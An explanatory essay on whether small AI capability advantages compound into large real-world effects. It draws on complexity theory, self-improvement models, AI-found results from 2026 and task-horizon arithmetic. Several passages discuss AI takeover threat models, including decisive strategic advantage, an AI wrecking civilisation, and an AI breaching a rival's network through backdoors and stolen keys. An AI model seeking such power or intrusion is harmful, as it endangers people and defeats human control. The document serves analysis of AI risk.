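# How far small capability advantages compound into large real-world effects

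## What is being claimed, and what counts as a small advantage?

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much better than its rivals a system must be for the difference to matter in the wider world. On one view, an AI that picks slightly better chess moves, or makes slightly fewer mistakes in a day's programming, can have disproportionately large effects because it repeats the gain thousands of times or runs as thousands of copies. On the opposing view, most problems worth solving are so hard, and the world so full of delays and rivals, that a slightly better problem-solver gets only slightly better results. The dispute goes back at least to the 1960s and draws on game ratings, the theory of algorithms and economics as much as on AI.

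An edge here means a small advantage in success rate, accuracy, speed or cost on a single task or decision. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that edges exist, but they disagree about what follows from having one, partly because "small edges have large effects" can mean at least three things.

### Contests, change and control

The most modest claim, and one that is hard to dispute, is that a small edge can decide a particular contest. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives two examples. A horse or an athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that trims the last one or two percent of waste from its routes can pull ahead of competitors whose profit margin is a few percent of revenue.

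A larger claim is that small advantages, combined with resources and copies, can change the world even if nobody defeats anybody. Gwern imagines a human brain emulated in software. It would solve no problem that the original brain could not, so its advantage on any single task might be zero. But if millions or billions of such minds ran on cheap hardware, Gwern would be surprised if society stayed much the same.

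The largest claim is that small edges can give one party lasting control. That takes a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all opponents combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly defined the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a lead is decisive depends on its setting, because a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

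Evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the next. A sprinter who wins every race by a hundredth of a second wins all the gold medals but gains no power over the other sprinters. Electricity transformed whole economies, but no electricity company came to control them, because its rivals and customers had electricity too.

The distinction matters in practice in late 2026. AI systems now work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leaders. Modest leads therefore already exist, while a vast one is still speculative. Governments and rivals would probably see the danger coming if an AI, or the people who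 hold it, needed a vast lead to gain dangerous power. But if a modest lead is enough, a system could become dangerous while its test scores looked only a little better than everyone else's. Causing a catastrophe also takes less of an advantage than gaining control. An AI could wreck much of civilisation and perish in the attempt without ever having held a decisive advantage.

### How small is small?

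If a system's accuracy on a task rises from 98% to 99%, its success rate goes up by one percentage point, its error rate halves from 2% to 1%, and its odds of success roughly double from 49:1 to 99:1. The same change can sound trivial or enormous depending on which of these measures is reported.

Whether the success rate or the error rate is the better measure depends on how individual results combine. When tasks are separate and about equally valuable, the success rate is the right measure. A courier who delivers 99 of every 100 parcels instead of 98 does about one percent more good. The error rate matters far more when a single mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% per step moves the first mistake, on average, from the 50th step to the 100th. The error rate also matters more when mistakes are rare but very serious, as in driving,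 where halving the number of crashes is a large gain even though nearly every trip was already safe.

Other outcomes require other comparisons. In a winner-take-all race, only the order of finishing matters, however small the gap. In business, the natural comparison is with the profit margin. If a shipping firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 cuts its costs by one percent, its profit rises by nearly a third, from 3 to 3.97.

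The choice of unit can also determine whether returns appear to diminish, meaning that each further unit of input (ability, effort, computing power) yields less than the one before. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found exponential growth in the computing power applied to chess and Go, but only linear growth in the programs' Elo ratings. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the expected result of a game between them. Thorstad takes this finding, along with similar ones for protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on.

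These are diminishing returns when measured in rating points, but the Elo scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one, so a program whose rating climbs steadily multiplies its odds against any opponent that doesn't improve. Neither unit is the single correct one, though rating points are perhaps closer to what people mean by skill and odds are closer to what happens in a match. This doesn't refute Thorstad's argument, since there is no obvious way to turn a slightly better weather forecast into odds of winning anything, and real-world opponents rarely stay the same. But "exponential inputs, linear outputs" shows less than it appears to unless we know what the outputs are used for.

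Growth rates have the same ambiguity. Thorstad points out that a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 is growing at a constant rate in relative terms and at an accelerating rate in absolute terms. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Intelligence is harder still to measure because it has no agreed unit. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, Thorstad observes, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he doubts that many readers will believe it. It is safer to judge an advantage by its effect on a stated outcome, such as matches won or costs saved, and to be wary of arguments that depend on a number for intelligence.

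### What makes an edge grow, and what holds it down

An edge can grow because a task has many steps. Step accuracy is the probability that a system carries out one step of a longer task correctly. Because it applies at every step, a slight difference in it can separate a system that usually finishes from one that usually does not. Repeated contests work similarly because luck evens out over many games. A player who wins 55% of single games will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time. Reinvestment works differently, by using a gain to increase whatever produced it, as when an investor puts profits back into the fund or an AI helps to design its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, treats the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as whether gains in thinking ability keep bringing returns once reinvested. They may not, and Toby Ord's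 definition of recursive self-improvement, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately includes cases where the gains fizzle out. More computing power lets the same system search further or work longer on a problem. Copying lets one good system do the work of many. Gwern contrasts a human Go champion, who takes fifteen years or more to train, with the game-playing program AlphaZero, which its owners can copy to another machine.

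Several things can keep a small advantage from compounding. Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that ten times the computing power solves an instance only slightly larger than before. Progress can also be limited by a bottleneck, a necessary part of a process that does not improve. If nine-tenths of a computation's running time shrinks to nothing and the last tenth stays the same, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Predictions have irreducible error, the part that no forecaster can remove because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. Two forecasters who have both reached that limit will do equally well, whatever the difference in their abilities. Finally, opponents respond by copying a successful method, buying the same tools or joining forces against whoever is ahead. A leader can sometimes overcome one of these limits by buying more computing power,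 which can solve a somewhat larger instance of a hard problem, but no amount of computing power will predict the toss of a fair coin.

### The debate since the 1960s

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would build better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. Good's machine starts with an enormous lead over people, so his argument alone doesn't show what a small advantage would do.

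In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would be much faster and would produce still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-quality mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that involves more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind would produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

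Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, whether or not it is any faster. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually produce the others. The speed and collective forms matter most for small advantages, because neither requires better judgement on any single decision. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman liken speed to a processor's clock rate and the collective form to running many processors in parallel, but find quality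 superintelligence poorly defined.

Gwern makes the most direct case that small advantages matter. Gwern argues that even if every agent faces the same computational limits, slight differences in performance on individual tasks can have large consequences, those consequences can compound, and many agents can share the same advantage. Gwern is replying to critics who argue from computational complexity, and reconstructs their argument premise by premise to reject it.

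One of those critics, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014) that the difficulty of designing a better mind probably grows faster than the mind's ability, so each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and the total levels off. He adds that corporations such as Intel already use the combined intelligence of tens of thousands of people and millions of processors to design better processors, and that no sudden takeoff has followed. Hertling replied in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) that the question is more like the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a chain of probabilities whose values nobody knows precisely.

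Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a related argument in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (Scientific American, 2018). He argued that some mathematical problems are provably so complicated that they will always challenge computers, and that intelligence is a collection of tasks of very different complexity, so machines will take over more work but still leave plenty for people. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, put more weight on surroundings in a 2017 essay. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary that intelligence is situational, that the present bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain, and that self-improving systems tend in practice to progress linearly or along an S-shaped curve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, responded with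 *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

More recent critics concede more about what AI can do. Barak and Edelman expect it to surpass people in many creative and technical fields. They deny that it would have much advantage in long-range strategy, where the world becomes too chaotic to predict, and they insist that it should be compared with humans who have capable AI tools of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and people to keep control of it. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading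 people to act against their own interests. Both pairs accept some version of the claim about changing the world but reject the claim about control.

Thorstad addresses a different hypothesis, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim for which nobody has supplied extraordinary evidence, and argues that the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits and the weak relationship between hardware and intelligence all count against it. But he allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A reader could accept his whole case against explosive growth and still think that a modest lead in the wrong hands is enough to do great harm.

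## Does computational complexity cap what a better problem-solver can achieve?

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, offers the most mathematical reason to expect small advantages to stay small. Ramez Naam applies the theory to most interesting real-world problems, including designing better minds, and Nathan Myhrvold applies it to mathematics.

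### How quickly problems outgrow computers

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n. They usually report worst-case complexity, which is this growth on a problem's hardest inputs. They ignore constant factors, so they treat a program that takes 5n^2 steps and one that takes 500n^2 steps as equally fast.

Suppose one computer can afford a trillion steps and a rival can afford a thousand times as many. What the rival gains depends on how the work grows:

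| Steps needed for an input of size n | Largest input with a trillion steps | Largest input with a thousand times more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| n^2 | 1 million | about 32 million |
| n^3 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^n | 39 | 49 |
| n! (1 × 2 × … × n) | 14 | 17 |

When the work grows as n^2, a thousand times more computing multiplies the solvable input size by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. When it grows as 2^n, each extra variable doubles the work. Ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so a thousand times more computing adds only about ten variables, whether the starting point is 39 variables or 39,000. The last row applies to finding the best order of n errands by trying every order.

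A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to take a stated value. Checking an assignment is easy, but there are 2^n assignments to try.

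In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a computer can translate every problem in NP into a 3-SAT problem without much extra work. Such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Problems with this property are NP-hard, and those that also belong to NP are NP-complete. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, is NP-hard. So are some problems about games. One example, from *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), a post on complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, is whether the player to move in Settlers of Catan can win immediately.

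Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson informally describes the open question as whether brute-force search, which tries exponentially many possibilities one by one, is ever essentially the best anyone can do. Most experts believe it sometimes is.

### Naam's model of self-improvement

Naam compares designing minds to simulating molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take time that grows as the square of the problem's size. He suspects that designing minds is similar, and that a mind twice as intelligent would be more than twice as hard to design.

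*Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, a follow-up post by Naam that Gwern quotes, presents a spreadsheet model built by a reader. "Intelligence" here means the ability to do AI research, and an entity of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to build as one of intelligence 1. If a builder with twice the intelligence can do twice the work, a builder of intelligence I can manage a difficulty of 4I, and its successor's intelligence is the square root of 4I. The generations run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on, converging on 4, where a builder can only reproduce its own level. If difficulty grows exponentially (as e^I), the ceiling falls to about 3.15. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway.

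The arithmetic is right, but it holds resources constant across generations. If the computing power available to the builders doubles each generation, and the work done is intelligence times resources, the first builder still produces a successor of intelligence 2. That successor has twice the resources, so it builds a mind of intelligence √(4 × 2 × 2) = 4, which builds one of √(4 × 4 × 4) = 8. Intelligence now doubles every generation even though the problem is as hard as before. A one-time increase in resources also raises the ceiling, which under square difficulty is always four times the resources. Ten times the computing power moves it from 4 to 40.

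Harsher assumptions about difficulty slow the growth but don't stop it. If difficulty grows as the cube of intelligence and resources double each generation, intelligence eventually rises by about 41 percent per generation. With exponential difficulty, it rises by a roughly fixed amount each generation, about 0.7 units in the long run. So the convergence in Naam's charts depends on fixed resources as well as on the difficulty of the problem. Naam partly acknowledged this, saying that the curves included hardware the AI designs for itself but left out other new hardware that arrives over time. Gwern observes that one could also plot the same relationship as the computing needed for each doubling of intelligence, which gives a curve that rises steeply but doesn't converge.

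Resources may not double, however. Ten doublings require 1,024 times the original computing power, and whether that much becomes available depends on money, chips and electricity, which are outside the scope of complexity theory.

Naam's first post contains a stronger claim that does not fit his own model. He wrote that if designing intelligence is an N^2 problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. In the model, the team has intelligence 1, the AI has 2 and its successor has 2.83, which is 141% of the AI's level. The 70% figure probably comes from dividing the square root of 2, about 1.41, by 2. That would be correct if an entity of intelligence 1 could build only another entity of intelligence 1, but then the team could never have built the AI. Naam may instead have been comparing 2.83 with the 4 that a second doubling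 would have produced, which also gives about 70%. Gwern's simpler objection is that an AI can copy its own software, so the best AI it can produce can hardly be worse than itself.

Gwern also argues that Naam was trying to refute the wrong claim. Naam wrote that 70% was "not escape velocity", but neither I. J. Good's argument nor Vernor Vinge's required intelligence to rise forever. Even if it seems small by the standards of science fiction, an improvement that stopped at four times the original research team's ability would be large for any laboratory.

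### From hard problems to small consequences

Myhrvold expected provably hard mathematics to keep people employed. He treated chess and Go as the impressive cases where machines had already won.

Gwern points out that chess and Go are themselves computationally hard in Myhrvold's sense. Deciding who wins from a given Go position, when the board can be any size, is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and may be larger. Computers overtook the best human players anyway, and by 2018 a human partner added nothing to the computer's play. The hardness result was correct, but it concerned boards that grow without limit, and it applied to human champions as much as to programs.

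To find where such arguments go wrong, Gwern reconstructs them as a chain of eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to carry out, such as planning routes, proving theorems or training neural networks, belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent therefore solves problems only slightly larger than the others can.
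4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small consequences, even in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will change little.

Gwern grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds each of the first five premises questionable or false. The first three steps concern complexity theory, but they depend on reading a narrow mathematical statement very broadly. Step 4 is about what a win is worth in competition, step 5 about how gains accumulate, and step 7 about what happens when there are millions of AIs, and these questions have little to do with complexity theory.

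### What NP-hardness leaves out

If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no algorithm can solve every instance exactly in polynomial time, but people rarely need an algorithm that meets all three conditions.

Typical inputs can be much easier than the worst ones. The fastest known travelling-salesman algorithm with a guarantee for every input takes roughly 2^n steps. For 85,900 cities, the number of steps has almost 26,000 digits, yet researchers have found the optimal tour for an instance of that size. Gwern also quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program translates its tasks into satisfiability problems like 3-SAT. The program found a plan for an airport-traffic benchmark by solving a formula with 1.46 million variables and about 142 million conditions. Formulas for airport traffic have a lot of structure that a good solver can exploit.

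The worst case matters more when an opponent chooses the input, so an agent with intelligent enemies can't always count on average performance. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, is usually faster than merge sort, but on some inputs its running time grows as the square of the number of items. An attacker who knows this can slow down a server that uses quicksort by sending it those inputs.

Accepting a nearly optimal answer often saves an enormous amount of computation. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimal length. Closing that gap would be worth very little to a shipping company, and could take more computing than finding the route did.

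Approximation also has limits, some of them proven. A vertex cover is a set of points in a network that touches every link. According to Computational Complexity, even if no point has more than three links, a polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor slightly below 145/144 of the smallest cover, or about 0.7%, would prove that P equals NP. This result concerns the worst case, but it shows that finding a nearly optimal solution isn't always easy.

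Randomised algorithms accept a small chance of error in exchange for speed. If each independent run of a test misses a fault half the time, the chance that 40 runs all miss it is about one in a trillion. Randomness looks like a weaker way around computational hardness than the others, because few complexity theorists expect it to make NP-hard problems tractable. One of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), shows that randomness gives no extra power to algorithms with very little memory.

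The most useful way around a complexity limit may be to change the problem. If engineers cannot make a car see as well as a human driver, they can fit it with laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow. Gwern's best example is espionage. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency seldom needed to break a cipher mathematically. It intercepted computers in the mail, planted backdoors, tapped private cables and stole keys. The difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important protections a system has. An AI trying to get into a rival's network would have the same options, which is one reason to be wary of arguments based on the hardness of a single well-defined problem.

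### How much larger is "slightly larger"?

The best agent can be well ahead of the rest even on a task that really is hard. Gwern argues this by pointing to the constant factors that complexity theorists leave out. These factors can make an exponential-time algorithm preferable to a polynomial-time one, as the computer scientist Alan Perlis joked. Careful code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, and a rich agent can use more machines.

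Constant-factor speed-ups are a good reply to Naam's n^2 examples but a weak one to his exponential examples. A hundredfold speed-up lets an n^2 algorithm handle ten times as much data in the same time, which is a substantial gain. The same speed-up adds only six or seven variables to a 2^n problem, and going from 50 variables to 100 takes about a quadrillion times as much computing.

A better method can reduce the exponent in a problem's running time, which faster hardware cannot do. Before October 2026, the best algorithms with a guarantee for every 3-SAT formula took about 1.307^n steps for n variables. Although this growth is still exponential, such an algorithm can handle about 101 variables in the time brute force needs for 39, ignoring constant factors, and the ratio of roughly 2.6 holds at every size.

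An attack on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme proposed as a defence against quantum computers, shows how much such an improvement can matter. *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a particular kind of hidden symmetry would make the scheme easier to break. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing. The attack still takes exponential time, but on HAWK-256, a reduced version that exists as a target for codebreakers, it cut the estimated work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering a key now takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If time is proportional to work, the older attack would have taken the same server about 28,000 years.

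For the two versions meant for real use, the estimates fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182. Those are much larger reductions, but they don't help a forger, because both attacks still require far too much computation to carry out. On an exponential problem, an advantage may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the instance somebody cares about lies between the old limit and the new one. Neither the complexity class nor the size of the improvement is enough to determine which.

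In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that if P differs from NP, the limit applies to every digital computer and plausibly to human brains as well. Robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics, or rules of thumb, were better than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution. The outcome of a contest depends on the difference in ability between the contestants, which a shared limit doesn't determine.

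### What the critics can still say

Gwern's conclusion that complexity classes offer little guidance about what agents can do seems too strong. Knowing that sorting takes about n log n steps is enough to conclude that sorting is easy, and knowing that the best general methods for simulating quantum systems take exponential time is good reason to expect difficulty. This heuristic has many exceptions, but it can still be useful. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that how efficiently a machine can compute something matters to the debate about machine minds, as well as whether it can compute it at all.

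The critics' case is strongest when it rests on the difficulty of finding a good approximation for a typical input, rather than on worst-case results about exact answers. Naam's chemistry example is already of this kind, since chemists gave up on exact solutions long ago and the computation needed for their approximations still grows quickly with the size of the problem. Cryptography is stronger evidence. A cipher is useful only if randomly chosen keys are hard to find, so its designers look for problems that are hard on average, and a nearly correct key is normally worthless. An AI with slightly better judgement gains almost nothing against a sound cipher unless it finds a flaw or bypasses the cipher.

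But this better argument requires evidence about each task. Naam also cited protein folding as an exponentially difficult problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of most proteins accurately, partly by learning from the many structures biologists had already worked out. Natural proteins are a special set of inputs, since evolution has favoured molecules that fold reliably. If the general version of a problem is hard, one should lower one's expectations somewhat, then check whether the cases that arise in practice have structure that a better solver could use.

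### Which barriers fell in 2026

Most claims that a problem is hard rest on assumptions, because computer scientists have proved few strong lower bounds (the minimum number of steps any algorithm must take). Fortnow acknowledged this in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), but thought nobody was likely to disprove the main assumptions soon. Several of them were tested ten years later, when AI systems produced a series of results in theoretical computer science.

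In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a draft from about two years earlier that gave his reasons for believing four of these assumptions. He believed that P differs from NP mainly because many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms, and because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. For the other three assumptions, which were refuted in October 2026, he had the failed attempts and his own opinion but no comparably broad theorem.

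The best-known conjectured limit was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. As late as 2024, Beame told students in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that the best algorithms for satisfiability barely improved on brute force. OpenAI's algorithm refutes both the hypothesis and its stronger version, SETH. It takes 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n) steps, and that exponent grows slightly more slowly than n (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). An internal Claude model had independently found a similar algorithm on October 16. It used 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm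 for 3-SAT* (2026).

The result is historic, but it gives nobody a faster way to solve formulas in practice. Using OpenAI's parameters, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search until a formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore tries every possibility on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. It also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, as Computational Complexity notes, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that there would be no immediate consequences for almost all people (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

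The other two assumptions concerned problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n^3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the core algorithm, which computes only selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. They had tried similar ideas, starting from a different algebraic identity, without success.

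These gains are minute. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than two percent of the steps, assuming the constant factor gets no worse. Halving the work would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms. But the discovery improved the known bounds for many problems at once, including comparing RNA structures. Researchers had spent years reducing one problem to another to show that the second must be hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that every such reduction is also an algorithm for the first problem, which can run faster once someone speeds up the second.

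Gasarch responded in Computational Complexity by moving the barriers rather than abandoning them. He suggested conjecturing that no algorithm for 3SUM has a running-time exponent below 1.5, at least until an AI finds one that does.

The refutations support Gwern less than they might seem to. Gwern listed the refutation of a widely believed conjecture as one practical way around a complexity barrier, but ranked it the least important, and the evidence so far supports that ranking. Asymptotic results, whether they show hardness or a speed-up, are a poor guide to what people can compute in practice.

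### The barriers that held, and the new ones

Research on matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic inside neural networks, has produced both methods that need fewer steps and a proof of how far such methods can go. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to just under 2.372. In October 2026 OpenAI's system lowered it to 2.25. In November the system proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.372 to 2.25 saves about two-thirds of the steps for matrices with 10,000 rows. But constant factors matter here too, and *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, relays the comment that nobody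 had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice.

AI systems also proved some problems hard. The permanent of a table of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, a quantity taught in linear algebra, except that every minus sign becomes a plus. For a 13-by-13 table, either formula has more than six billion terms, but the determinant has a shortcut. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Claude's November 2026 proof that the permanent has no comparably efficient one, because no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the table's size. The proof confirmed Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture and, unlike most hardness results, rests on no unproved assumption.

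OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the unique games conjecture. This implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a vertex cover smaller than about twice the minimum on every network. In 2016 Computational Complexity gave that limit as one of two examples of what the field's assumptions implied. The other was that no algorithm could substantially beat the n^2 method for measuring how many edits separate two strings of text. The first example is now better supported. The second may still be true, but it lost its main support when SETH was refuted.

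How these results were obtained is also evidence against the first steps of the complexity argument. Theorem proving is on Gwern's list of hard tasks, and searching for a proof of limited length is NP-hard in general. Yet according to thezvi, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution found. It produced solutions to 372 major open problems but, as Computational Complexity reports, failed on more than 90% of what it tried. The problems' complexity class didn't indicate which ones the model would solve, and a few hundred successes were enough to change the field.

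P versus NP is still open in December 2026. Fortnow wrote in October that none of that month's results brought an answer closer, and Claude's November theorem settles only a related algebraic question. A proof that P differs from NP would confirm what most computer scientists already assume when they design software. Aaronson thinks a proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

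## How much longer a task can a slightly more reliable system finish?

Some tasks are hard only because they are long. Most people can add two numbers correctly, but few could do ten thousand sums in a row without a mistake. For tasks like this, we can use a system's accuracy on each step to calculate how long a task it can finish.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the relationship from two simplifying assumptions. First, a system carries out every step correctly with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier. Second, it never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. The horizon length H at a chosen success rate s is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to s. Setting p^H = s and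 taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The table also shows that a system's 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon, whatever its error rate.

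Under this formula, the same progress can look slow when measured by step accuracy and fast when measured by task length. Suppose a series of models has step accuracies of 98%, 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. The gains shrink from one percentage point to an eighth of a point, so a chart of accuracy flattens. But the 50% horizons roughly double each time, from 34 steps to 69, 138, 277 and 554. Sinha and colleagues argue that short-task benchmarks may therefore give a false impression that AI progress is slowing.

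This conversion between two measures does not show how hard it is to halve the error rate, however. If each halving takes ten times as much computing power, so does each doubling of the horizon. The horizon also cannot grow without limit if some errors are irreducible. If one step in 200 depends on a guess that no system could make reliably, the 50% horizon stays below about 140 steps.

The size of the advantage also depends on the length of the task. With step accuracies of 99% and 99.5%, the success rates on a 10-step task are 90% and 95%. On a 100-step task they are 37% and 61%, which is a large practical difference. On a 1,000-step task the better system is more than 150 times as likely to succeed, but its chance is still only 0.7%, so the advantage is of little use unless somebody can make hundreds of attempts and recognise the one that worked. As with the attack on the HAWK signature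 scheme, a better system gains most when the task is beyond the old limit but within the new one.

### An experiment with running totals

Sinha and colleagues suspected that many of the failures of language models at long tasks were slips in carrying out a plan the model already had, although critics often conclude from such failures that the models cannot reason. To test this, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task tested only execution, because the model was given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the dictionary.

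One study tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Google's Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), telling the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A system that was about 95% accurate on every turn would do equally badly, so near-perfect accuracy on the first turn did not reliably predict accuracy on later ones. Larger models lasted considerably longer, with no clear sign of diminishing returns, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law.

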